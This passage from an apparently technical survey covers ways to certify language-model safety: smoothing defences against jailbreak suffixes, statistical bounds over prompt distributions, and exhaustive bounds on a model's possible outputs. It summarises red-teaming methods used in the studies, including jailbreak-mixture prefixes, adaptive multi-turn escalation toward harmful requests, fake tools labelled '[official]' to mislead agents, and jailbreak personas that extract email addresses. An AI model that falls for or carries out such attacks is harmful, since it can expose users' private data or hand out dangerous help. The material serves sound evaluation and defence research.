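The masking bound holds for any classifier and any choice of changed words, whereas SmoothLLM's formula depends on an unproven assumption about the model and the attack. Chen and colleagues object that the formula therefore gives no certificate for an individual prompt.

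Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, with attacks built from 500 harmful requests. The success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero at some value of $k$. For scattered replacements on Llama 2, it followed the curve

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

This gives a rate of about 5.8% after five changed characters and 2.0% after ten, and the rate never falls below 1.3%. When the system overwrote an unbroken block instead, the fitted rate was 9.7% after ten characters and levelled off at 4.3%.

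Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable", under which an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the formula for $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$ and turns it into a lower bound. They call the original assumption overly conservative, but it is overly optimistic, because assuming that a damaged attack always fails makes the defence look safer than it is. Their correction lowers the guaranteed success rate.

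In their worked case, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The fitted curve gives $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the system replaces 24. With these numbers, $\alpha$ is at least 0.93, and the formula gives a defence success rate of 98.6% with three copies and more than 99.99% with the ten they suggest.

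The gain from voting depends on how the remaining 5% is spread across attack strings. If every attack string survives in 5% of its copies, a majority vote almost always stops it. If 5% of the strings survive in nearly every copy, voting doesn't help against them, and the defence stops about 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. These cases can't be told apart from a success rate averaged over many strings. An attacker could also search for strings that survive random changes, and the analysis doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the random copies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra add that their curves may not hold for other models, and that attacks written in ordinary language need a higher $k$.

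### A detector with a very low threshold

Chen and colleagues make no assumption about the attack. They certify a safety detector, which is a language model instructed to label requests as safe or unsafe, but they don't certify the response to the request. Their system masks each token with probability $\beta$ or replaces it with a random one, and another model repairs the text before the detector reads it.

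In the main tests $\beta$ was only 10%, so a changed token remains in about 90% of the copies and a majority vote can't be certified. They use a much lower threshold instead. The system treats a prompt as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 22,000. When an attacker changes $d$ tokens, masking hides all of them in a share $\beta^d$ of the copies. If the detector flagged a share $p$ before the attack, it still flags at least

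$$p - (1-\beta^d)$$

For a prompt with $p = 99.9\%$, the remaining share is at least 9.9% after one changed token and at least 0.9% after two, both far above the threshold. It may be zero after three, so the certificate covers up to two changed tokens.

On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the average radius with random replacement was 2.02 tokens for a GPT-4o detector, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B. When Chen and colleagues recalculated a set of these results with thresholds of 10% and 50%, the average radius fell to zero. The low threshold works like erase-and-check, which rejects a prompt if the filter flags even one shortened version, and it carries a similar risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold using harmless prompts for which the detector flagged none of 100,000 random copies, but they didn't measure the false alarm rate on a separate set of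 prompts.

The radii are small partly because the requests are short, so changing a few key words can remove the harmful meaning altogether. Chen and colleagues marked these words by hand and estimated that, on average, the meaning survives any 2.12 changes, so GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is close to the largest one could reasonably expect. The method does less well on longer prompts. When the team repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.62, even with more noise.

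Chen and colleagues also attacked several defences with a stronger version of a known jailbreak method that optimises against the whole defended system. Defences without randomness, such as filters and added safety instructions, left refusal rates of 0 to 2%, while randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, kept them at 62 to 88%. They don't take this as proof of safety, because random changes make it hard for the attack to tell which edits help. The attack added 20 tokens, enough to change how a detector interprets the request, while the certificates cover about two substitutions. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because the attack tests counted refusals and the certificates apply to the detector's label.

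For attacks at the end of a prompt, they added padding, left the first ten tokens unaltered and randomised the rest. The average radius for Llama-3-8B rose to 6.41 substitutions. The proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so this radius doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who appends six tokens.

### Text and images together

Some harmful messages consist of a picture and a caption that are each harmless alone. Separate certificates for the text and the image don't protect against an attacker who changes both. Suppose "unsafe" has 75% of the votes, and a permitted change to either part could shift the vote by up to 20 points. Either change alone leaves "unsafe" with at least 55%, but both together could remove its majority.

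*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates one bound for both text and image. The system replaces random tokens in the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. For every noisy pair of text and image, the proof takes the ratio of the pair's likelihood before and after the attack. In the worst case, the model's "unsafe" votes all fall on the pairs whose likelihood the attack reduces by the largest factor. Because the image noise varies continuously, a single cut-off on this ratio identifies the worst case exactly, and the calculation takes less than a second.

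They tested the safety classifier LLaVA-Guard on 400 memes whose image and text it considered safe separately but unsafe together. The averages below come from 100 of these for which the text-only or joint method certified something, so they overstate the protection for a typical meme. The attacker may add tokens to the end of the text.

| Method | Image radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
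| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 (with one added token) | 3.07 |

Joint protection weakens the guarantees only slightly here, but if the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the text, the average text radius falls from 1.02 for the text-only method to 0.33 for the joint one. These certificates use the same very low threshold as those of Chen and colleagues. Smoothing also lowers the classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs, mainly because replacing words changes the meaning of the text.

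### How many copies each input needs

The number of copies limits the vote share that a sample can establish. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit on the share at confidence $1-\delta$ is $\delta^{1/n}$. In the example with 50 words, 100 unanimous copies show with 95% confidence that the share is at least 97%, which is enough to certify five changed words. Certifying a sixth requires about 240 unanimous copies.

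The detector certificates need far more. With $\beta = 10\%$, a radius of four tokens requires a share above 99.9946%, and establishing this with 99% confidence takes about 85,000 copies even if the detector flags every one. The experiments used these numbers:

| Work | Copies per input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 95% |
| Delattre and colleagues | 10,000 | 99% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 100,000 | 99.9% |
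| Chen and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 99% |

Chen and colleagues needed about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors to compute their full set of certificates, with 50 prompts in each configuration. Delattre and colleagues needed about 500 seconds per meme on one H100, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Seferis and colleagues argue that image smoothing can use a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000 copies with little loss. For text, Chen and colleagues calculated that cutting the number of copies from a million to 10,000 would lower the average radius from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens with masks.

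A service that uses the detector must also run many copies of every incoming prompt, because the certificate describes the share of flagged copies, not the label of any one copy. If an attack reduces this share to just above one in 22,000, a service that checks 1,000 copies will miss the attack about 95% of the time.

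## Statistical certificates over a distribution of prompts

Randomized smoothing samples altered copies of one prompt to prove a guarantee that covers every small change to it. An evaluator who only wants to know how often a model behaves well can estimate this directly from prompts sampled from a distribution. This method needs no wrapper or access to the weights, and the result applies to the model itself. The number of samples depends only on the required precision, not on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts.

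### From a count to a bound

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a prompt distribution $D$ and an oracle.
2. Draw $n$ prompts from $D$ independently.
3. Run the model on each prompt and apply the oracle to the response.
4. Count the successes, $k$, and calculate bounds on the true success rate $p$.

The bounds usually come from the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934. Its lower limit $p_L$ is the success rate at which $k$ or more successes would have a probability of only $\delta/2$. Its upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would be equally unlikely:

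$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{2}, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{2}$$

Software solves these equations with the quantile function $Q$ of the Beta distribution:

$$p_L = Q\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k,\, n-k+1\right), \qquad p_U = Q\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, k+1,\, n-k\right)$$

If there are no successes, $p_L$ is 0. If there are no failures, $p_U$ is 1 and the equation for the lower bound simplifies to $p_L^{\,n} = \delta/2$. A model that succeeds on all 250 of 250 prompts therefore has a lower bound of $0.025^{1/250} \approx 0.985$ at 95% confidence. An evaluator who doesn't need an upper bound can assign the whole 5% error probability to the lower bound, which raises it to 0.988.

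Rare failures take many more draws. To show with 95% confidence (one-sided) that a model fails less than once in 10,000 prompts, the evaluator needs enough draws that a model failing at exactly that rate would get through them all with a probability of at most 5%:

$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 29{,}956$$

A useful approximation is three divided by the failure rate. A single failure among the draws raises the requirement to about 47,400.

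Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative: they usually contain the true rate more often than the stated confidence level, and never less often. This makes them slightly wider. The number of successes is a whole number, so the probability that the interval misses the true rate on a given side can rarely be exactly $\delta/2$, and the method keeps it at or below that level. For example, with 50 draws and a true success rate of 99%, the 95% interval contains the true rate 98.6% of the time.

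### Bias under random prefixes

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary and colleagues applied this procedure to counterfactual bias, which occurs when a model's responses differ in substance only because the prompts mention different demographic groups. For example, their system, LLMCert-B, might prompt a model to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. Each draw puts the same random prefix before both prompts. The oracle then compares the two responses, and the pair counts as one success or failure.

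The mixture distribution builds each prefix from a well-known jailbreak. It keeps all of that jailbreak's instructions, randomly inserts instructions from other jailbreaks between them, and replaces a few tokens with arbitrary ones. The main experiment used 250 sentences about professions, with 50 draws per certificate. Each certificate took a minute or two. The table shows the average bounds on the probability of an unbiased pair.

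| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Random tokens | Mixture of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

The models look almost the same without a prefix but differ clearly under the jailbreak mixtures. The intervals near the top are about as good as 50 draws allow, since 50 successes out of 50 give a lower bound of 0.929, so they can't distinguish a model that is never biased from one that is biased in one case out of fifteen. The table makes the average rates look more uncertain than they are, however. If the draws for different sentences are independent, the 12,500 draws together give a model's average rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

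A high score doesn't always mean that the model gave a fair answer. Claude and Llama often counted as unbiased because they refused to respond to either prompt, and the same happened with GPT-4 in a second experiment on racial stereotypes.

### Whole conversations

In *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extended the procedure to attackers who approach a harmful subject gradually. They took 68 harmful requests about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons. For each, they generated 100 less harmful questions, typically about a person or book connected with the subject, and linked questions with similar meanings in a graph. Each draw is a whole conversation, which counts as harmful if any response fulfils the original request. The questions within a conversation may depend on one another, because only the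 conversations have to be independent.

The simplest distribution picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak. Another follows links through the graph. An adaptive one moves closer to the harmful request when the model answers and further away when it refuses. The researchers sampled 50 conversations per request and distribution, with GPT-4o as the oracle. These are the median bounds on the probability of a harmful conversation for the 40 cybercrime requests:

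| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |

The jailbreaks worked on the weaker models but had little effect on gpt-oss and Claude, which were more vulnerable to the adaptive questions. For chemical and biological requests, Claude's median lower and upper bounds were 0.1% and 10.6% under every distribution. These bounds correspond to one harmful conversation out of 50, so even the best result in the study is consistent with a failure rate of one in ten.

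### Tools that strangers publish

AI agents often choose tools from a catalogue that anyone can add to. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) certifies how often an agent picks a suitable tool when the catalogue contains misleading ones. A search program narrows 300 tools to ten, and a language model then picks one based on the names and descriptions. In each trial, a second language model writes five fake tools, then writes five new ones based on which tool the agent picked, for up to ten rounds. A program then makes the fakes more convincing, for example by copying the input format of a real tool or adding "[official]" to the name.

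A trial counts as a success only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in every round. After 1,000 trials, the method calculates a one-sided upper bound on the success rate, $Q(0.95;\, k+1,\, n-k)$. An upper bound can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is reliable. According to *CAGE* (2026), a later paper on agents that use tools, the project's first version, ToolCert, certified lower bounds instead.

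With the ordinary catalogue, four models chose correctly 71 to 77% of the time. With fake tools designed to look authoritative, or near-copies that crowded out the real tool, the upper bound on correct choices was about 20% after ten rounds. For authoritative fakes, the bound rose only to 43% when the researchers ensured that a suitable tool was always among the ten. Fakes that requested administrator rights had a smaller effect, with a bound of 65%.

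The drop from above 70% to 20% overstates the effect of the fakes, because the first figure is for a single choice and the second requires ten correct choices in a row. The bound for authoritative fakes after one round, 50%, is the fairer comparison and still shows a large loss.

### A language for specifications

Each of these studies needed its own program to generate prompts. *Lumos*, by Chaudhary and colleagues, is a programming language for writing such programs. The programmer represents the possible scenarios as a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text, such as questions or objects on a road. The program picks part of the graph at random and turns it into a prompt. One command sets the permitted error probability, the number of draws and the statistical method, and another passes on the oracle's verdict. The language keeps the draws independent, which the bounds require and which is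 easy to get wrong in a handwritten script.

One Lumos program tests models that interpret images for self-driving cars. It randomly places a barrier on the road or leaves the road clear, and a simulator renders the scene in heavy rain. The model is asked whether the vehicle must stop, and its answer is checked against whether the program placed a barrier. The table gives 95% bounds on the rate of correct answers, each computed from 200 images.

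| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Must the vehicle stop? | Llava-1.5-7B | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |

The bounds establish that Qwen's answers about right turns in rain were nearly always wrong, which Chaudhary and colleagues describe as a critical safety failure. But the correct answer was always "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. In the example they give, Qwen was excessively cautious, advising against turning because of poor visibility. Llava's result for stopping in clear weather is more worrying, since its errors included calling the road clear when a barrier was close ahead.

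A second experiment tested whether jailbreak prefixes make Qwen-3 (4B) reveal email addresses. For each prompt, the program used BEAVER to bound the probability that a response contains no private data, instead of sampling one response. It then combined the results for 50 prompts into an interval using the empirical Bernstein method, which relies on the sample variance. Averaged over ten specifications, the lower and upper bounds on this probability were 0.52 and 0.76. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 leaks data at least 24% of the time, but the 95% applies to each specification separately, not to their average.

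When the researchers instead sampled one ordinary response per prompt, the bounds were 0.94 and 0.99. The two results are compatible because BEAVER's bounds use the model's raw probabilities, while the ordinary responses were generated with its default decoding settings. The sampling result is more informative for a company that runs the model with those settings.

Chaudhary and colleagues also write that major companies have already adopted statistical certification, and cite Amazon. Amazon's December 2025 technical report on its Nova 2 models mentions the method in one sentence, which lists the framework from the multi-turn study among several benchmarks that the company built with partners. Amazon says that its models performed strongly but gives no bounds. Three of the multi-turn study's six authors worked at Amazon, so this is evidence of use only by a company that helped develop the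 method.

### Random changes that keep the meaning

Prompt distributions can also describe ordinary variation, such as typing errors, invisible characters or a different layout. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (May 2026) derives a guarantee for such changes from the margin between the model's internal scores for the correct answer and the next best answer, rather than from a count.

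Random changes to a prompt spread out the margin and can shift its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity lies $t$ or more standard deviations from its average with probability at most $1/t^2$. A model therefore keeps the right answer on at least 90% of the altered versions if the average margin, after the shift, is more than $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations above zero. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* estimates the shift for each prompt with a linear formula and subtracts it from the scores, which the paper calls debiasing.

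Debiasing raised the share of examples certified against layout changes from 9.4% to 55.7% for Qwen-3-8B and from 7.9% to 17.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also derives a guaranteed accuracy for new examples from the same task, which rose from 2.0% to 37.9% for Qwen. Accuracy on unaltered prompts fell by about 3% for Qwen and 5% for Llama. The experiments covered only tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy before debiasing, and nearly all of these tasks required a single-token answer.

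These guarantees are cautious because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible spread. The certified examples were guaranteed only 90% accuracy when altered, but kept nearly 100%. An evaluator who can run the altered prompts could get the same 90% guarantee for one example, at 95% confidence, from 29 correct answers in 29 draws, without access to the weights. The margin method is mainly useful for avoiding those extra runs.

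### The evaluator chooses the distribution

A certificate holds only for the specified distribution, and choosing a different one can change the result. Mistral-7B was almost never biased after random tokens but was biased in most cases after jailbreak mixtures. The choice can also affect comparisons between models. In the multi-turn study, gpt-oss was clearly safer than Llama against random questions with jailbreaks, but the two models' intervals overlapped for adaptive questions. A developer could therefore pick a distribution that favours its own model.

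A common defence of these certificates is that a formal specification at least makes the choice of distribution public, so critics can inspect the program that generates the prompts, change it and run it again. This defence is stronger for bad results than for good ones. If a model often fails on prompts that anyone can easily generate, the failure matters even if tests on another distribution would have missed it. But a high success rate is weak evidence about prompts outside the distribution.

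A certificate over $D$ can also bound the failure rate in real use if real use resembles $D$. If no prompt is more than $c$ times as likely in real use as under $D$, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the failure rate under $D$. The model with 250 successes out of 250 fails on at most 1.5% of prompts from $D$, so with $c = 10$ it fails on at most 15% in use. If users send prompts that $D$ can never produce, no finite $c$ exists and the bound doesn't apply.

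### Rare failures

A model that fails on 7% of prompts still has about a 2.7% chance of a perfect score on 50 draws, the number used in the bias and conversation studies. Certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 draws, and even that rate would allow up to 100 failures a day in a service that answers a million prompts daily. Chaudhary and colleagues describe their bias certificates as statements about average behaviour, because the prefixes do not come from a worst-case search.

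One remedy is to sample more from the prompts that are likely to cause failures. Yeon and colleagues did this by letting the generator see the agent's previous choice. With the same number of attempts, the upper bound for authoritative fakes was 20% with this feedback and 37% without it. The feedback exposes more failures for the same computation, but the rate then applies to a persistent opponent rather than to ordinary use. It also depends on how good the generator is, and a stronger one might lower the bound further.

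### Errors by the oracle

The bounds account for the luck of the draw but not for mistakes by the oracle. If the oracle disagrees with the truth on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the draws from $D$, the true success rate can differ from the measured one by at most $\epsilon$, so a safe interval is

$$[\,p_L - \epsilon,\; p_U + \epsilon\,]$$

The correction can be large. The bias detector for the sentences about professions agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. If it is wrong in 24% of draws, a lower bound of 0.92 falls to 0.68, and Mistral's upper bound of 0.42 rises to 0.66.

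Yeon and colleagues checked 200 of their oracle's decisions by hand and agreed with 93% of them. When they reclassified the choices it had wrongly accepted as failures, the two lowest bounds moved by at most 0.05. But this correction can only lower an upper bound on success, and their claim could be false if the oracle wrongly rejected suitable choices. If all the disagreements were of this kind, the 20% bound would rise to about 27%, which would still support the conclusion that the agents are fragile.

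An evaluator can also certify the oracle. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* bounds the error rate of models that classify responses as safe or unsafe. The simplest way is to calculate an interval like the ones above from held-out labelled examples. But labelled safety data are scarce, so the paper's method uses the same examples for training and for the certificate.

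The error rate on the training examples is too optimistic, because training fitted the judge to them. PAC-Bayes bounds add a penalty that grows with the amount of information the judge could have absorbed. If $L$ bits are enough to write down everything that training changed, a simplified and slightly weaker version of the bound states that, with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{2n}}$$

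To keep $L$ small, the researchers left an existing safety model unchanged and trained as little as one number per layer. For a 32-layer model, they rounded each number to two bits and added one shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. Recording the description's length brings this to about 90. The penalty is then about 0.21 with 792 training examples and 0.01 with 300,567. LoRA, the standard method for lightweight fine-tuning, needed at least 800,000 bits, which makes the bound useless even on the larger dataset.

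On that larger dataset, BeaverTails, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* certifies upper limits of 16.9 to 22.6% on the error rates of five judges, close to the 16.2 to 21.3% measured on test data. On the smaller one, Egida, the limits are 36 to 40%, about twice the measured error. The judges' simplicity also makes their error rate on BeaverTails 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than with LoRA.

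Setting aside data for a standard bound is often better than using a PAC-Bayes bound. On the two smallest datasets, reserving about 10% of the examples was enough to make the standard bound tighter. On a third, 1% was enough, and on BeaverTails the two methods differed by at most 0.03.

If a judge with a certified error rate of 17% had served as the oracle for the model with 250 successes out of 250, subtracting that error rate would reduce the lower bound from 0.985 to about 0.81. The confidence would fall from 95% to 90%, since either certificate could be wrong. The subtraction is valid only if the judge's labelled examples came from the same prompts and the same model as the 250 draws, so the BeaverTails figures can't correct the multi-turn results. Correcting them would require people to label a sample of those conversations.

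## Bounds on everything a model might answer to one prompt

Most of the statistical certificates above use one sampled response per prompt. This works for an average over many prompts but reveals little about any single prompt. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses to a prompt, a tester who draws one response has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Mistakes by the judge model may explain part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one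 response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if every response were harmless. The judge must have made mistakes less often than that on Olmo's responses, because it flagged a response to only 17.9% of the requests.

To avoid drawing 10,000 responses, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew $k$ responses $y_i$ from a version of the model that they had steered towards harmful answers, then corrected for the steering by weighting each harmful response:

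$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a response under the original and the steered model, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. With 500 draws, this method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average but isn't a bound. If the steered model rarely writes some kind of harmful response that the original writes more often, a sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

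### Truncated trees

A search can replace the random draws. The possible responses form a tree that starts from the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that sequence. The tree is too large to explore in full, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives about $7.6 \times 10^{25}$ five-token sequences.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a set total probability or a maximum number, and put the rest in a separate end state. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the exact probability of a property in the reduced tree of possible continuations. For example, when Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" by five tokens, they found a 3.7% probability of a male-leaning text and a 0.3% probability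 of a female-leaning one. Each calculation took more than 13 hours.

These figures are exact only for the reduced tree. The search kept tokens up to 80% of the probability at each step, so after five steps it may have covered as little as $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the total probability, or less where the 15-token limit cut the list short. The true probability of a male-leaning text could be much higher than 3.7%.

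*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes et al., 2026) applied the same kind of truncation to 100 harmful requests. None of the four models tested gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding, but harmful continuations in the truncated trees had a probability of 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. The trees were eight tokens deep, with at most two branches per step, so the judge assessed only the first few words of each response. A response that starts by agreeing to help may still end in a refusal.

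### Two bounds from one tree

A truncated tree gives a lower limit on the probability of a violation, since the discarded branches may contain more violations. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, calculates an upper limit as well. It starts from the empty response and repeatedly expands one unfinished response, using a single forward pass to get the probabilities of all its next tokens. The oracle checks the finished responses. Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability of reaching a sequence $s$. The probability $P$ that a response has the required property then lies between

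$$P_{LB} = \sum_{s\ \text{satisfies}} \mu(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{UB} = 1 - \sum_{s\ \text{violates}} \mu(s)$$

where the sums cover the finished responses found so far. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the leaves that the search hasn't yet resolved.

Suppose the first token is a, b or c, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After a, the model stops 90% of the time, and the response "a" is safe. After b, it stops 80% of the time, and the response "b" is a violation.

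| Forward pass | Expanded | Found safe | Found violating | Unresolved | Bounds on the safe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty response | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | a | 0.54 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.54 to 1 |
| 3 | b | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

The unresolved 0.22 consists of 0.06 for longer responses that start with "a", 0.06 for longer responses that start with "b", and 0.10 for "c". If the next pass shows that the model always stops after "c" and that this response is safe, the bounds become 0.64 and 0.76.

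Every possible response is either a finished leaf or a continuation of exactly one unresolved leaf, and the probabilities of a leaf's continuations sum to that of the leaf. The lower bound counts all the unresolved responses as violating the property, and the upper bound counts none of them as violating it. Both bounds therefore hold after every step, with certainty rather than at a confidence level, and the search can stop at any time.

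To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each expansion, but it adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound, so the bounds remain valid. It can also abandon a branch once the response contains a violation that later tokens cannot undo, such as an insecure line of code. The December 2025 version worked only for properties whose violations cannot be undone. The November 2026 revision accepts any oracle that can judge a finished response.

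### Expanding the most probable leaf

BEAVER always expands the unfinished leaf with the highest probability. It stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when it has used its budget of forward passes.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. To reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, any search must expand every unfinished sequence with a probability above $\varepsilon$. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so BEAVER finds the more probable sequences before their less probable continuations and expands exactly the required ones. There are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of these at each length, so with 32-token responses and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

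This result concerns the number of passes needed to reach a tolerance, not the width of the gap after a given number of passes. If a were the start of a long answer, expanding it first would settle none of the probability, while expanding b would immediately settle 0.24 of it. The gap can still be wide once the tolerance is reached, because thousands of small leaves can add up. For Qwen3-4B on a coding task, the average gap was 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.001 and 0.15 at 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance took five to seven times as many forward passes.

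### Tests on five models

The December 2025 version included a test in which models had to answer math word problems with a formula. Averaged over 100 problems, the lower and upper bounds on Qwen3-4B's probability of giving a correct formula were 34.3% and 35.6%, after about 25 forward passes per problem. The bounds can be this tight because formulas are short and can be written in few ways.

The revised version tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a jailbreak in the system prompt:

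- **Privacy:** The prompt lists five people with their email addresses and then names a sixth person. The response must not contain any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email collection.
- **Secure code:** The model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line. The response must not match any of a detector's patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity:** The model finishes a sentence, and no part of the response may score 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier.

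Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on good behaviour is below 90%, which proves that the model violates the rule in more than 10% of its responses. A prompt is safe if the lower bound is above 90%, and all others remain undecided.

The baseline for BEAVER is a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses and adds the probability of each new one to the safe or the violating total. The sampling verifier's bounds are also certain, but it wastes computation by redrawing likely responses. On the privacy task, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling took about 13 times as many forward passes. The table shows both methods' results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on 300 prompts per task.

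| Task | Method | Risky | Safe | Open | Forward passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | BEAVER | 97 | 57 | 146 | 320,000 |
| Secure code | Sampling verifier | 95 | 29 | 176 | 530,000 |
| Toxicity | BEAVER | 93 | 74 | 133 | 175,000 |
| Toxicity | Sampling verifier | 4 | 64 | 232 | 740,000 |

Averaged over the five models, BEAVER took 3.5 seconds per prompt on the privacy task and about two minutes per prompt on each of the other tasks. It processed 32 prompts at once, so a full run of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes. Each model ran on one H100 GPU, except the largest, which needed two.

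The sampling verifier is a weak comparison because it ignores how often each response occurs. A tester who accepts 95% confidence can count the sampled responses that violate the rule. If 12 of 40 do, a Clopper-Pearson interval puts the violation rate above 16%. At 32 tokens each, the 40 responses take at most 1,280 forward passes, close to BEAVER's average of 1,139 on secure code. Counting could settle many of the open prompts, since it works however much the responses vary in wording. BEAVER's main advantage over counting is that its verdict on a prompt is certain, given the oracle.

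### From one prompt to a distribution

These verdicts can be combined with random draws of prompts. In the Lumos experiment on email addresses, the researchers averaged BEAVER's bounds over the prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues count the risky prompts and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for their share of the distribution. This share helps show whether a model with an average violation rate of 10% always fails on a few prompts or occasionally fails on all of them.

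As in the bias study, a program builds the jailbreaks by inserting random instructions, but here it inserts them into a persona that presents the request as legitimate. The table shows how many of 300 prompts were risky and, in brackets, the lower 95% limit on risky prompts' share of the distribution.

| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45.2%) | 103 (29.0%) | 54 (13.8%) |
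| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (42.6%) | 117 (33.4%) | 281 (90.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48.2%) | 120 (34.4%) | 262 (83.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (46.5%) | 97 (27.1%) | 93 (25.8%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (44.5%) | 155 (45.9%) | 279 (89.5%) |

For privacy, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky for each of the five models, with 95% confidence for each model taken separately. A lower bound of 40.8% holds for all five at once with about 97% confidence. The intervals' upper limits don't bound the true share of risky prompts, because some of the open prompts may also be risky.

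The 10,000 prompts in the privacy distribution concern only 50 people and use variations of a single persona, so the 42% doesn't describe Enron addresses or jailbreaks in general. The oracle only checks whether the response contains the address, so it can't distinguish an address the model memorised from one it guessed from the person's name.

### Searching only for harm

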